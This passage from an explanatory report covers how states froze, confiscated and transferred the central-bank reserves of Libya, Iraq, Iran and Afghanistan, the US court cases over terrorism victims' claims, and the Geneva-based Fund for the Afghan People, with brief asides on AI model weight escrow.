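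The Council unanimously passed Resolution 2819 on 14 April 2026 (Security Council Report, *May 2026 Monthly Forecast*). The resolution allows the fund to replace its global custodian, the bank that looks after its holdings across many markets. The fund had earlier asked to end its relationship with HSBC. But the sanctions committee must approve each transfer in advance and agree that it is unavoidable. The frozen assets must also stay within the same jurisdiction, so Libya cannot move them to a country it trusts more.

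The following month the UN updated its guidance on interest on frozen assets, urging states to preserve the assets' value for the Libyan people, according to Global Sanctions' *UN updates Libya sanctions guidance on frozen assets* (2026).

### Iraq: from a freeze to confiscation

The United States froze Iraq's assets on 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait. Four days later, Security Council Resolution 661 barred all states from making funds available to the Iraqi government, so Iraq had little to gain from keeping assets with custodians in other countries.

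On 20 March 2003, as the American-led invasion of Iraq began, President Bush confiscated about $1.7 billion of the Iraqi assets frozen in the United States. Carter had lacked the power to do this to Iran, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 Congress added it to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act through section 106 of the USA PATRIOT Act. *Message to the Congress Reporting on Confiscation and Vesting* (Bush, 2003) cites this power as the basis for the confiscation. The President can use it only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack on the United States, so *Executive Order 13290* (Bush, 2003) formally determined that the United States and Iraq were engaged in armed hostilities.

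Bush told Congress that the money would help to rebuild Iraq and that he had drafted the order to respect existing court orders as far as possible (Bush 2003, in *House Document 108-51*). Even so, Iraq lost ownership of the money, and the US government, which had taken it, decided how to spend it on Iraq's behalf.

On 22 May 2003, after the fall of Saddam Hussein's government, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1483, which required states to freeze that government's funds in their territory and transfer them immediately to the new Development Fund for Iraq. States could hold back money only if a court, arbitrator or public authority had already granted someone a claim on it. The United States and Britain, as the occupying powers, directed the Fund's spending.

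Iraq had large unpaid debts, and its creditors might have tried to attach the money as soon as it left the frozen accounts. The Council therefore protected the Fund from most legal proceedings, at first until the end of 2007. Executive Order 13303 shielded the Fund from creditors in American courts and exempted it from the earlier freeze and confiscation orders. *Executive Order 13315* (Bush, 2003) blocked the property of Saddam's former officials and their families.

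The Fund's account was at the New York Fed, so assets that Iraq had held in many countries ended up in the United States, which had just confiscated Iraqi money. *EU should move Russian account out of Belgium to gain strategic options* (Dixon, Buchheit and Singh, 2026) cites the transfer as a precedent for moving Russia's reserves to a new custodian.

### When spreading assets helps

Suppose a state divides its reserves equally among three countries, each with a 10 per cent chance of freezing them. If the three governments decide independently, the chance of losing access to everything falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The chance of losing access to at least a third of the reserves rises to about 27 per cent, and the average loss stays the same. If the governments always act together, the chance of losing access to everything remains 10 per cent, so dividing the reserves does not reduce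 the risk.

Libya's London deposit was only partly independent of the United States, because it was held in dollars at an American bank. According to the UK Treasury's papers, the 1986 freeze did not cover American banks' foreign subsidiaries, or non-dollar accounts at their branches. A sterling deposit at a British bank would have stayed available throughout the freeze, without a lawsuit. The custodian's country of incorporation and the currency it owes can therefore matter as much as the city where it keeps the account.

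Governments can also act together without the Security Council, as the United States and its allies did when they froze Russia's reserves in 2022. A decryption key split among custodians in allied countries would face the same risk. The risk is particularly hard to avoid for reserves, because the dollar, euro, yen and pound all come from countries that often impose sanctions together. A state that wants to keep reserves outside this group has to accept assets that are harder to sell or spend in a crisis.

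## Afghanistan, 2021: the freeze at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York

The Taliban, the Islamist movement that the United States had fought for 20 years, took Kabul in August 2021. Afghanistan's central bank, Da Afghanistan Bank, then lost access to about $7 billion in New York without any new order. President Joe Biden did not sign an order about the money until six months later. Presidents Carter and Reagan, by contrast, had frozen Iranian and Libyan assets with signed orders that named the depositor.

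### What the central bank held

When American-led forces removed the first Taliban government in 2001, Afghanistan's central bank had $90,000 in foreign exchange. By June 2021 it had more than $10 billion in assets, most of them from foreign donors, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Havlish v. Taliban; Aliganga v. Taliban* (2025). The Congressional Research Service counts $9.5 billion of this as international reserves in *Afghanistan Central Bank Reserves* (2023).

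Afghanistan had about $9 billion in state assets abroad when Kabul fell, and the New York Fed held roughly $7 billion of that in bonds, cash and gold, according to *United States Establishes Fund for the Afghan People*. The other $2 billion or so was mainly in Europe.

The Taliban therefore captured a central bank with very little money in it. Its acting governor, Ajmal Ahmady, had fled the country. Three days after the Taliban entered Kabul, he estimated on Twitter that they could reach perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the reserves, which would be $10 million to $20 million. In the same thread, which Lincoln Daily News' *Afghan central bank's $10 billion stash mostly not within reach* quotes, he wrote that he expected the rest to be frozen and added "(confirmed?)", so even the head of the depositor was unsure about the freeze.

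### How access stopped

According to the Second Circuit, the US Treasury blocked the Afghan central bank's assets on 15 August 2021, the day Kabul fell. The Congressional Research Service dates the hold a few days later. The date mattered when victims of terrorism tried to collect from the reserves, because the court asked who had controlled the central bank on the day of the block.

According to Lawfare's *What's Happening with Afghanistan's Assets?*, the administration imposed the freeze by notifying American financial institutions that it did not recognise any Taliban authority over the central bank's assets. Federal law required the institutions to follow that view. Two separate obstacles then kept the money where it was.

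Existing sanctions were one obstacle to paying the Taliban. The United States had designated the Taliban as a terrorist group in July 2002, under an order that President Bush issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001. American institutions may not deal in any property in which a designated group has an interest, so the New York Fed would have violated the sanctions if it had paid out money on a Taliban official's instructions.

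It was less clear whether the Taliban now had an interest in everything the Afghan state owned. OFAC avoided the question until at least February 2022, and a commentary published alongside OFAC's *License No. DABRESERVES-EO-2022-886895-1* (2022) calls the agency "strategically silent". Either answer would have been awkward, because a yes would have made ordinary dealings with Afghan ministries illegal and helped the victims who held judgments against the Taliban, while a no would have weakened the basis for the freeze.

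The other obstacle was that it was unclear who could sign for the Afghan central bank. The New York Fed acts on instructions from the people a depositor has listed as authorised signatories, and many of the central bank's senior officials had left Afghanistan or gone into hiding. On 23 August the Taliban appointed its own acting governor. The old officials might no longer have had authority to sign, and the Taliban's appointees answered to a government that the United States did not recognise. *United States Establishes Fund for the Afghan People* reports that the Treasury cited "uncertainty regarding who could authorize transactions".

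Under section 25B of the Federal Reserve Act, the Secretary of State can certify who has authority over a foreign state's account. A Federal Reserve Bank that pays on that person's instructions is then protected from claims that it paid the wrong party. Without a certificate, a bank that pays the wrong party may have to pay again.

Lifting the sanctions would therefore not have been enough to give the Taliban the money. Russia's recognition of the Taliban government in July 2025 did not help either, because only American recognition counts in New York. An escrow agreement that entitles a state to AI model weights could face the same problem after a coup or a disputed election, since the escrow holder's host government may decide who represents that state.

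### The order of 11 February 2022

*Protecting Certain Property of Da Afghanistan Bank* (Biden, 2022), or Executive Order 14064, gave the freeze its own legal basis by blocking all the Afghan central bank's property at American financial institutions. The order overrode any existing contract or licence and replaced earlier orders where they affected the same property. Other American institutions had to move any of this property they held into a single account at the New York Fed.

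Emergency powers require a threat to the United States. Carter had cited Iran's conduct as the threat, while Biden cited the humanitarian crisis in Afghanistan and the possible collapse of its economy. Biden's order described preserving the central bank's assets as essential to dealing with that crisis. Although nobody had been able to move the money for six months, the order also included the usual statement that advance notice would allow the owner to move it.

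An OFAC licence issued the same day as the order divided the money by authorising the New York Fed to transfer $3.5 billion to a separate blocked account. This half could be spent only "for the benefit of the people of Afghanistan", on the instructions of someone the Secretary of State had certified under section 25B. The other $3.5 billion stayed where it was while the courts considered the victims' claims.

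The government left the families of people killed on 11 September free to argue in court for the second half of the reserves, and so far they have lost. Some critics wrongly thought Biden had given the families that half. Ahlman (2022), for example, wrote in *Biden's Decision on Frozen Afghanistan Money Is Tantamount to Mass Murder* that the administration intended to split the assets between the families and the Afghan people.

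### What the New York Fed did

The New York Fed kept the account frozen, then moved money when the government told it to. In September 2021, two groups of victims served it with writs that tied up billions of dollars of the reserves. By autumn it faced these rival claims as well as sanctions and an unresolved question about who could sign for the account. After the February 2022 order, it separated the two halves of the reserves. A judge modified the writs so that the first half could leave, and the Secretary of State certified two people to control it. The host government thus decided both that the custodian could pay and who counted as the depositor. The two people had the money sent to a Swiss account for a new fund based in Geneva.

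The New York Fed had no lawful way to refuse the freeze. Executive Order 14064 overrides its account agreement and names it as one of the institutions that may not release the property. It might have had more discretion over the transfer, because OFAC worded the licence as an authorisation, but the Second Circuit describes the licence as directing the transfer. Even if the New York Fed could have refused the transfer, doing so would have kept $3.5 billion frozen, which would not have helped the depositor.

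The New York Fed also had little motive to refuse the freeze, since it is part of the American central bank and has a stated aim of protecting US foreign relations. Paying the Taliban's appointees would have exposed it to penalties and to a second claim for the same money from whichever government Washington later recognised, while holding the money carried almost no risk.

The New York Fed cares about its reputation with other central banks. In a different case, it warned that if central bank immunity in the United States became less certain, the effects on dollar deposits and the financial system "could be profound". The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Use of Afghanistan’s Foreign Reserves to Satisfy Judgments Against the Taliban* quotes this warning to support the Afghan state against private creditors, not to challenge the Treasury's freeze.

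### Effects on banks, the currency and trade

Da Afghanistan Bank lost the ability to sell dollars from its reserves just as Afghans were trying to withdraw their savings. The afghani lost considerable value after August 2021, and banks ran short of cash. Afghanistan cannot print its own banknotes, so the central bank couldn't easily relieve the shortage of afghanis either. About 85 per cent of Afghans had no bank account in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of them still depended on cash, and many struggled to buy food even where shops had it.

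Ahlman reported in February 2022 that trade suffered because importers could not raise the money to pay for goods in advance, and exporters also struggled to finance their businesses. The Open Society Justice Initiative describes a downward spiral in business and trade after the banking sector collapsed. Neither source gives a figure for the lost trade.

Figures for the whole economy combine the effects of several shocks. Output fell by more than 20 per cent immediately after the takeover and by another 6.2 per cent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan* (2026), which attributes the decline partly to the loss of aid. Before August 2021, donors paid for more than half of the government's $6 billion annual budget and as much as 80 per cent of all public spending. Most of this aid stopped at about the same time as access to the reserves.

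Aid was income that paid for salaries, clinics and schools. The reserves were savings that supported the currency and the banks, and the government had not been living off them. The end of aid is therefore a likelier cause of teachers going unpaid than the freeze, which Ahlman blames. The freeze better explains the shortage of dollars, although sanctions on the Taliban also contributed by making foreign banks wary of Afghan customers.

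The loss of aid seems to have done more lasting damage than the freeze. The afghani has been relatively stable since March 2022, when some foreign aid was returning but the reserves were still frozen. *Da Afghanistan Bank's Foreign Exchange Reserves*, published by the London School of Economics, credits humanitarian aid with a crucial role in stabilising the currency. Aid brings in foreign currency, which can replace some of the dollars that a central bank would otherwise sell.

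The United States then ended its aid in 2025, and the currency again held its value. A dollar had cost about 80 afghanis before the takeover. On 25 November 2026 it cost 66.95, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *Hanif urges UNAMA to help lift sanctions, release Afghanistan’s frozen reserves* (2026).

The banks have taken longer to recover. Private deposits had grown to almost $3 billion by March 2026 (Prime's *Объем вкладов на счетах в афганских банках достиг трех миллиардов долларов* (2026)). But customers still faced restrictions on their accounts in October, when a deputy governor of the central bank promised to lift them all by the end of the Afghan year in March 2027 (Sputnik Afghanistan's *بانک مرکزی افغانستان* (2026)).

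Afghanistan remains poor. The World Bank estimates that the economy grew by 4.3 per cent in the 2025 financial year, but so many refugees returned that output per person fell by 4 per cent. The UN expects nearly 22 million people, almost half the population, to need humanitarian help in 2026.

### The case for the freeze

The US government's main argument is that the reserves belong to the Afghan state, and that a group which seized power by force has no right to them. In a February 2022 court filing, the US government distinguished a state from its government and said that an unrecognised regime is not entitled to the state's property.

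The changes at the central bank supported this caution. Its new acting governor was reportedly a Taliban loyalist, and the Taliban appears to have chosen two deputy governors who were under American terrorism sanctions. Washington has set three conditions for returning the first half of the money: the central bank must show that it is independent of political interference, introduce adequate controls against money laundering and terrorist financing, and accept an outside assessment and monitor.

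The American position hardened after a US drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, in Kabul in July 2022. The administration then said it would not release any reserves to rebuild the central bank's capital. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) argued that the people calling for the money's return meant well but had overlooked real constraints.

Some members of Congress also wanted to keep the money as leverage, particularly over the treatment of women. The freeze has kept the money from the Taliban but has not changed how the group governs. The Congressional Research Service finds that the Taliban has shown no willingness to compromise on important issues in return for recognition, aid or sanctions relief, and its restrictions on women and girls remain extreme.

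### The case against it

The Taliban's acting foreign minister wrote to Congress in November 2021 that the freeze was the root cause of Afghans' financial insecurity. China, Russia, Iran, Pakistan and Uzbekistan also called for the money's release. In August 2022, more than 70 economists asked Biden to return the full $7 billion to Afghanistan's central bank promptly.

Shah Mehrabi, an economics professor in the United States who sits on the central bank's supreme council, told Ahlman that all the reserves belonged to the Afghan people and that releasing only part would continue to hurt them. Humanitarian aid can feed people, but it does not give a central bank the means to stop a bank run. Niland (2026) still makes a similar case in *Do Afghan lives matter?*, urging the Geneva fund to recapitalise the central bank.

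The objection is strongest for the winter of 2021 to 2022, when banks were short of cash and aid had not yet recovered. The Congressional Research Service raised the possibility of small, monitored releases, which would have reduced but not eliminated the risk of the Taliban diverting the money. The benefits of releasing money now would probably be smaller. According to the London School of Economics paper, hopes for the reserves are exaggerated, but commercial banks should be allowed to use their share to repay depositors.

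### Where the money is in late 2026

The freeze that Biden ordered has continued under President Donald Trump. A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Trump extended this one on 20 January 2026. His notice, the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Widespread Humanitarian Crisis* (2026), repeats Biden's reasoning about the welfare of the Afghan people, although Trump's administration had by then cancelled its aid programmes in Afghanistan.

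About $3.5 billion is still blocked at the New York Fed. The victims lost on appeal in August 2025, and the full appeals court declined to rehear the case in March 2026 (Transnational Litigation Blog's *Havlish v. Taliban* (2026)). In October the attorneys general of 30 American states asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to Ariana News' *Thirty US states seek access to Afghan assets for 9/11 victims* (2026). The half that went to Switzerland had grown to nearly $4 billion by March 2025, and the fund had paid out none of it.

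Afghanistan cannot access its reserves in Europe either. *Под двумя замками* (Sechkin and Kostina, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reported in June that the United States and the EU were refusing to discuss a release. On 25 November the Taliban's economy minister, Din Mohammad Hanif, asked the head of the UN mission in Kabul to help get the money back.

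## Terrorism victims' claims on the Iranian and Afghan central banks

A freeze stops a depositor from moving its money out of its creditors' reach. American law also allows victims of terrorism to collect from some assets once the government has frozen them, even if the assets belong to a central bank. Victims of attacks that American courts blamed on Iran received about $1.75 billion from Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi, after Congress passed a law specifically for their case. Victims of the Taliban have claimed the $3.5 billion of Afghan reserves still frozen in New York, but so far the courts have rejected their claims.

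### How frozen assets lose their immunity

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 (FSIA) generally prevents people from suing foreign states and their agencies in American courts, and from taking their property to satisfy a judgment. A claimant needs an exception to each rule. The Act gives extra protection to property that a foreign central bank holds for its own account.

In 1996 Congress added an exception that lets American victims of terrorism sue any state the US government has designated as a sponsor of terrorism. Iran has been designated since 1984. Victims won large judgments against it, usually without Iran appearing in court, but they could rarely find Iranian property that the law allowed them to take.

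Section 201 of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) was Congress's answer. Most of the Act deals with insurance, but this section allows victims to collect from a foreign state's or terrorist group's assets on three conditions:

- The victims have a judgment, for an act of terrorism, against a "terrorist party". This can be a terrorist, a terrorist organisation or a designated state sponsor.
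- The US government has blocked the assets under its sanctions powers.
- The assets belong to the terrorist party or to its "agency or instrumentality", such as a bank that it controls.

Section 201 applies regardless of any other law, so it overrides central bank immunity. Suppose a family has won a judgment against Iran for $10 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages, and Bank Markazi has $15 million of reserves with a bank in New York. If the account is not frozen, central bank immunity prevents the family from collecting. Once the President freezes it, the family can collect the $10 million but not the punitive damages, because section 201 covers only compensation.

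This also weakens the President's bargaining position. In 1981 President Carter cancelled the attachments on Iran's assets to exchange the money for the hostages. Section 201 allows a president to shield only diplomatic and consular property from victims' claims. A president can still lift the freeze before a court hands the assets over, but keeping them frozen for bargaining risks losing them to private claimants.

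### Bank Markazi's bonds in New York

Bank Markazi held its bonds through a chain of custodians. It had an account with Banca UBAE, an Italian bank, which had an account with Clearstream, a central securities depository in Luxembourg. Clearstream held the bonds through an account at Citibank in New York. Relatives of the 241 American servicemen who died in the 1983 bombing of a barracks in Beirut traced the bonds to Citibank, and a court barred transfer of the bonds in 2008. In February 2012 President Barack Obama froze all the Iranian government's property in the United States, including the central bank's.

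The freeze allowed the victims to invoke TRIA, but Bank Markazi still had a defence. Citibank's customer was Clearstream, so under New York law the assets at Citibank arguably did not belong to Iran. Congress removed this defence in August 2012. A section of the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act overrode state law and made the assets available to the victims, identifying them by the docket number of the victims' lawsuit. The judge had to find only that Iran had a beneficial interest in the money and that nobody else had a constitutionally protected interest in it.

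Bank Markazi argued that Congress had decided a court case under the guise of passing a law. In April 2016, the Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to two in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson*. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that Congress may change the law that applies to a pending case, even if the change covers only that case, as long as a court still applies the new law to the facts. Citing *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, she also wrote that Congress and the President had long controlled what happened to frozen foreign property.

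In a dissent joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, Chief Justice John Roberts imagined two neighbours arguing about a fence. One has a letter supporting his claim, the other has the official map, and the legislature passes a law making the letter conclusive in their case. The legislature would have decided the case, even though a court would still hold a hearing.

More than 1,000 victims and relatives had claims on Bank Markazi's money. Holding the money through European custodians had given the bank a plausible legal defence, but the host government's legislature could abolish that defence while the case was under way.

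### Clearstream's conflicting orders

The victims also pursued about $1.68 billion that Clearstream had collected in dollars on other bonds it held for Bank Markazi. Clearstream kept the balance on its books in Luxembourg, but it did business in New York. In 2017 the federal appeals court in New York held that a judge might be able to order Clearstream to bring the money there. In 2019 Congress extended the 2012 statute to Iranian assets that a foreign custodian holds abroad, provided that the custodian does business in the United States. In March 2023 Judge Loretta Preska ordered Clearstream to hand over the money.

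Meanwhile, Bank Markazi had sued Clearstream and Banca UBAE in Luxembourg in January 2018 for about $4.9 billion, including the assets that American courts had awarded to the victims. It also obtained an order forbidding Clearstream to send the remaining money to the United States unless a Luxembourg court first recognised the American judgment. Recognition was unlikely, because in 2019 a Luxembourg court had refused to enforce a judgment that families of people killed on 11 September 2001 had won against Iran, on the grounds that Iran was immune.

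If Clearstream obeyed the New York court, it would pay out $1.68 billion and might still owe Bank Markazi the same amount in Luxembourg. If it obeyed the Luxembourg court, it risked contempt in New York, where it needs bank accounts to handle dollars. It had already paid the US Treasury $152 million in 2014 to settle allegations about how it had held Iranian securities through New York.

The appeals court eased some of this pressure in November 2024 by setting aside Preska's order. It held that Congress had removed the assets' immunity but not Bank Markazi's own immunity from lawsuits. Preska then had to consider whether the case could continue against Clearstream alone, and whether state law allowed the transfer.

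Bank Markazi therefore fared better with the money it held in Luxembourg than with the money it held in New York, all of which it lost. The Luxembourg location gave it delay and a second court, but not access to the money. The location of an escrow holder for AI model weights could matter in the same limited way. A company in a neutral country would still have to take American court orders seriously if it did much of its business in the United States.

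### What the International Court of Justice held

Iran took its complaint to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in June 2016, two months after losing in the US Supreme Court. It relied on a 1955 treaty of friendship with the United States. In 2019 the ICJ ruled that the treaty did not cover sovereign immunity, so it could not decide whether the United States had violated Bank Markazi's immunity.

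Iran then had to rely on the treaty's protection for companies. On 30 March 2023, in *Certain Iranian Assets*, the judges held by ten votes to five that Bank Markazi was not a company in the treaty's sense. It had bought its bonds as part of its work as a central bank, a sovereign function, not a commercial one. The claim for the $1.75 billion therefore failed for lack of jurisdiction.

Iran won on behalf of other Iranian companies whose assets American courts had taken. The ICJ found that the United States had treated them unreasonably and owed compensation, and gave the two governments 24 months to agree on the amount. But the ICJ did not examine the largest loss, Bank Markazi's, because it could not rule on a claim for a central bank. American law had stripped Bank Markazi of its protection as a central bank.

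### The claims on Afghanistan's reserves

Some of the Taliban's victims already had judgments against the group, mainly for the attacks of 11 September, when it was sheltering al-Qaeda. These were default judgments, which a court can give when the defendant does not appear. The creditors, who included families and insurance companies, wanted the New York Fed to turn over the frozen money. Victims of the 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania did not yet have judgments, so they asked for an attachment.

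In August 2022, a magistrate judge recommended that the court refuse the first group, according to *Havlish v. Taliban / In re 9/11 Attacks / Owens v. Taliban*, a case page by the Center for Constitutional Rights, an American legal advocacy group that supported the Afghan side. Judge George Daniels agreed on 21 February 2023. He reasoned that the Taliban had to pay for its own crimes, and that a court could not treat the Afghan state's money as the Taliban's without in effect recognising the Taliban as Afghanistan's government, which only the President can do. A second judge refused the embassy victims, ruling that the central bank was immune.

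Seven Afghan civil society groups supported these outcomes on appeal. They said the victims deserved compensation, but taking it from the reserves would punish Afghans rather than the Taliban (Center for Constitutional Rights' *Afghan Groups Urge Court to Affirm Billions in Blocked Afghan Central Bank*).

On 26 August 2025 the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, ruled against both groups of victims. Judge José Cabranes wrote the opinion, Judge Guido Calabresi joined it and Judge Richard Sullivan dissented from the main holdings. The victims asked all the active judges to rehear the case. The court refused on 19 March 2026, with five of the 13 judges dissenting in two separate opinions.

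The judges disagreed about whether the central bank, Da Afghanistan Bank, counted as an arm of Afghanistan and was therefore immune. The embassy victims' claims depended entirely on this question, because TRIA helps only people who already have a judgment, and they did not. The judges also disagreed about whether the bank's assets were those of a Taliban agency as well, which depended on a date. If they were, TRIA would override any immunity.

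| | Is Afghanistan a "foreign state" under the FSIA? | Is the central bank its agency? | When must the bank be a Taliban agency for TRIA to apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabranes and Calabresi | Yes, because the President recognises it | Yes | When the government blocks the assets |
| Sullivan and three others | No | No, it is the Taliban's | When a court orders the turnover |
| Menashi | Yes, because the President recognises it | No | When a court orders the turnover |

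### Is the central bank an arm of Afghanistan?

The FSIA does not define "foreign state". The majority in 2025 held that the President's formal recognition determines whether an entity is one. The United States still recognises Afghanistan as a state, though not the Taliban as its government.

Sullivan called this the "notional State of pre-Taliban Afghanistan". In the opinions published with the refusal by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, he pointed out that the old government no longer exists, that its embassies have had to close and that the Taliban runs the country. He would have applied a test the court had used for more than 30 years, based on whether an entity has the attributes of a state, including territory, a population, self-government and foreign relations. If recognition alone were enough, he wrote, a president could recognise Disneyland or Facebook and protect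 it from lawsuits.

Sullivan also objected that the majority had given the executive back part of its old role in deciding immunity. Before 1976, the State Department told courts case by case whether a foreign government was immune, and foreign governments pressed it to intervene on their behalf. Congress passed the FSIA to give these decisions to judges.

Judge Steven Menashi also voted to rehear the case, but he agreed with the majority on this point. He argued that Congress told judges to decide whether a foreign state has immunity in a particular case, but not whether the state exists. Otherwise a court in New York could decide that Afghanistan was not a state while a court in Texas decided that it was. Two judges who voted against rehearing wrote separately to endorse this part of his opinion.

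Menashi disagreed with the majority about the bank, arguing that Afghanistan neither owned nor controlled it, because the Taliban had installed its own people and made the rules there. Sullivan agreed, noting that the Taliban had barred women from working at the bank and required its flag at meetings. He also mocked the majority for relying on a 2007 doctoral dissertation, which neither side had cited, to show that the Afghan state owned the bank's capital. In filings in 2022 and 2023, however, the executive had told the trial courts that the bank was an agency of the Afghan state. Sullivan dismissed the later filings as brief letters from a previous administration, and the government filed no such statement in the appeal.

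A legal scholar writing for the Transnational Litigation Blog thought the result was correct but all the opinions were flawed. The scholar favours having courts consider both American recognition and the criteria of international law when deciding whether an entity is a state. Afghanistan meets both tests, since the United States still recognises it and international organisations still treat it as a state. The scholar rejected Menashi's suggestion that a court would intrude on the President's recognition power if it disagreed with him about immunity. The Supreme Court struck down a passport law in 2015 for intruding on that power, but a passport is a diplomatic document, whereas immunity concerns only the power of courts.

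The article's main criticism is that the usual test of state control works badly for central banks. Courts normally look for signs that a state runs an agency, such as whether it hires the staff. But governments often make central banks independent on purpose, so a well-run central bank could lose its immunity because of that independence. The Taliban also governs Afghanistan, so its control of the central bank looks much like state control. Under the article's proposed test, courts would instead ask whether the bank performs a sovereign function such as monetary policy. This seems better than the dissenters' test, under which judges would have to examine staffing and party influence at foreign central banks before deciding whether their reserves were protected.

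The majority's rule protects depositors less than the result in this case suggests. Afghanistan kept its immunity because the President recognised it. If a president withdrew that recognition, the majority's reasoning would offer the central bank little protection, and the same president could also freeze its money.

### Which day counts

The US Treasury blocked the Afghan central bank's reserves in August 2021, eight days before the Taliban appointed its own head of the bank. The bank was therefore not yet a Taliban agency on the day of the freeze, though it arguably was by the time the victims asked for the money.

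The majority chose the date of the freeze. It reasoned that a terrorist group that takes over an institution whose assets are already frozen can never have used those assets for terrorism. Sullivan replied that TRIA contains no such limit and that Congress wrote it broadly so victims could collect from whatever frozen assets were available. Sullivan added that when courts apply the FSIA's own rules on taking property, they look at the situation at the time of the seizure. Menashi reached the same conclusion as Sullivan.

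The dissenters have a reasonable textual argument, because the statute refers to the blocked assets "of" a terrorist party's agency and does not mention the past. But under their reading, the Taliban's victory in Kabul would have had the odd effect of making these reserves available to pay the Taliban's debts, even though the Taliban did not build them up and has not been able to spend them.

Under the majority's rule, the timing of a freeze matters a great deal. If the Treasury had waited until September 2021, the victims could have argued that the Taliban already controlled the Afghan central bank when the freeze took effect. The prompt freeze helped protect the reserves from private creditors, although it also kept them from Afghanistan. Timing would not have mattered for Bank Markazi, which was an Iranian state institution throughout.

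Afghanistan's mission to the UN, which does not represent the Taliban, gave the appeals court another reason to reject the claims. In a brief published by the Center for Constitutional Rights (2023), the mission argued that TRIA removes a foreign state's immunity only if the United States has designated that state as a sponsor of terrorism. The United States had designated Iran but not Afghanistan. On this view the date would not matter, because the reserves belong to the Afghan state.

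### The petition to the Supreme Court

After losing in March 2026, both groups of victims prepared to petition the Supreme Court for certiorari, an order agreeing to hear a case, which requires the votes of four of the nine justices. Their *Application for Extension of Time to File a Petition for Certiorari* (2026) covered seven related proceedings. On 18 June, the date of the last entry in the U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Fiona Havlish, et al., Applicants v. The Taliban, et al* (2026), Justice Sotomayor extended the filing deadline from 2 July to 31 August.

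In early October Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, and her counterparts in 29 other states filed a brief supporting the victims. They argued that the appeals court had misread TRIA, and that victims may collect from the blocked assets whether or not the Taliban had taken over the government when the freeze began. According to NewsRadio 600 WMT's *Iowa Leading Coalition of States Demanding 9/11 Victims and Families Receive Frozen* (2026), the states said their citizens were among those who had won about $17 billion in judgments against the Taliban. If all the creditors shared the $3.5 billion in proportion to their judgments, each would receive about 21 cents per dollar owed. The station's headline calls the money "Frozen Taliban Funds", but whether it belongs to the Taliban is a question the courts have been asked to decide.

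The dissents give the Supreme Court some reason to take the case. Sullivan wrote that no other federal appeals court had let the President's recognition decisions determine the scope of the FSIA, and he cited a 2023 ruling about Venezuela from the appeals court in Philadelphia that supported the opposite view. Menashi answered that no appeals court had ever overruled a president's recognition of a state. A scholar writing on the Transnational Litigation Blog urged the Court to leave the ruling alone.

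### What Congress could do

The victims could also get the money through Congress. After the magistrate judge's recommendation in August 2022, a group of victims' families asked for legislation to send the $3.5 billion to the US Victims of State Sponsored Terrorism Fund, CBS News reported. Congress created that fund in 2015 to pay people with final judgments against state sponsors of terrorism. It gets its money from fines and penalties and had paid out more than $3 billion.

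These families were partly competing with the creditors in court, and complained that the money had been "inadvertently earmarked for only a very small group of victims". When creditors compete, the first to serve writs on the custodian usually have the best claim, and two groups had served theirs in September 2021. A fund would spread the money among far more people, including many whose claims are unrelated to the Taliban.

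Such a law would need to override the central bank's immunity, but *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* suggests that Congress could write one for the Afghan reserves alone, even while the victims' case was still in court. In December 2022 Congress instead set aside up to $2.7 billion of public money for people who had lost a husband, wife or parent on 11 September, which helped many of the families without taking anything from the Afghan central bank.

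## Switzerland as a neutral place of custody

In 2022, half of the reserves that Afghanistan's central bank held in the United States was moved to Switzerland. Victims of terrorism had claimed the other half, but they lost in New York. Switzerland also froze the assets that Russia's central bank kept there that year. Switzerland had a long reputation for neutrality and was at war with neither country, but neither central bank has got its money back.

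### The Fund for the Afghan People

The Fund for the Afghan People is a charitable foundation under Swiss law, based in Geneva. The US Secretary of State had certified its founders, two Afghan economists, to control the first $3.5 billion of the reserves. They were Anwar ul-Haq Ahady, a former finance minister and central bank governor, and Shah Mehrabi of the central bank's supreme council. The two had the money sent to the Fund's account at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel.

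The US State Department maintains that it only "identified" and "certified" the two men. In a reply to a congressional inquiry, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, an American watchdog, saw no real difference between that and selecting them (SIGAR, 2024). A State Department official said publicly that the US government had listed former Afghan officials, looked into their pasts and picked the two it trusted most. He admitted that the process was neither open nor democratic.

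The Fund's statutes require at least three trustees, one of whom must live in Switzerland. The four current trustees are Ahady, Mehrabi, a US official and a Swiss diplomat. They serve renewable two-year terms. The US government chooses its own representative, and the sitting trustees fill any other vacancy. USIP listed the US ambassador to Switzerland as the American trustee. The seat later went to the US Treasury, and the Afghan Fund now lists Jonathan Greenstein, the Treasury's acting under secretary for international affairs, as its holder.

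The American trustee also chaired the first three meetings. At the first, in Geneva in November 2022, the board agreed in principle to have Afghan co-chairs, according to the *Readout of Fund for the Afghan People Board Meeting* (2022). Ahady and Mehrabi took over as co-chairs in June 2023. Mehrabi had wanted a technical member from Da Afghanistan Bank on the board, but he did not persuade the others. The central bank therefore has no vote on money that came from its account, though one of the trustees also helps govern the bank.

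### The voting rule and the American conditions

Board decisions must be unanimous, so any trustee can veto one by voting against it. Abstaining does not block a decision. Changing the statutes also takes a unanimous vote, so a majority cannot abolish the veto. The other trustees may remove a colleague for cause, such as a breach of duty, but if they removed the American, the US government would choose the replacement.

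The statutes allow the trustees to return money to Da Afghanistan Bank and set no conditions for doing so. They also permit payments to supply Afghan banks with cash, support the exchange rate, service the country's debts or do anything else that benefits the Afghan people. The US government's conditions on political independence, financial controls and outside monitoring bind the Fund in practice because the American trustee can veto its decisions.

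Unlike the agreement behind the 1981 London escrow, the Geneva statutes name no event that triggers a release, so nothing Da Afghanistan Bank does can oblige the trustees to pay.

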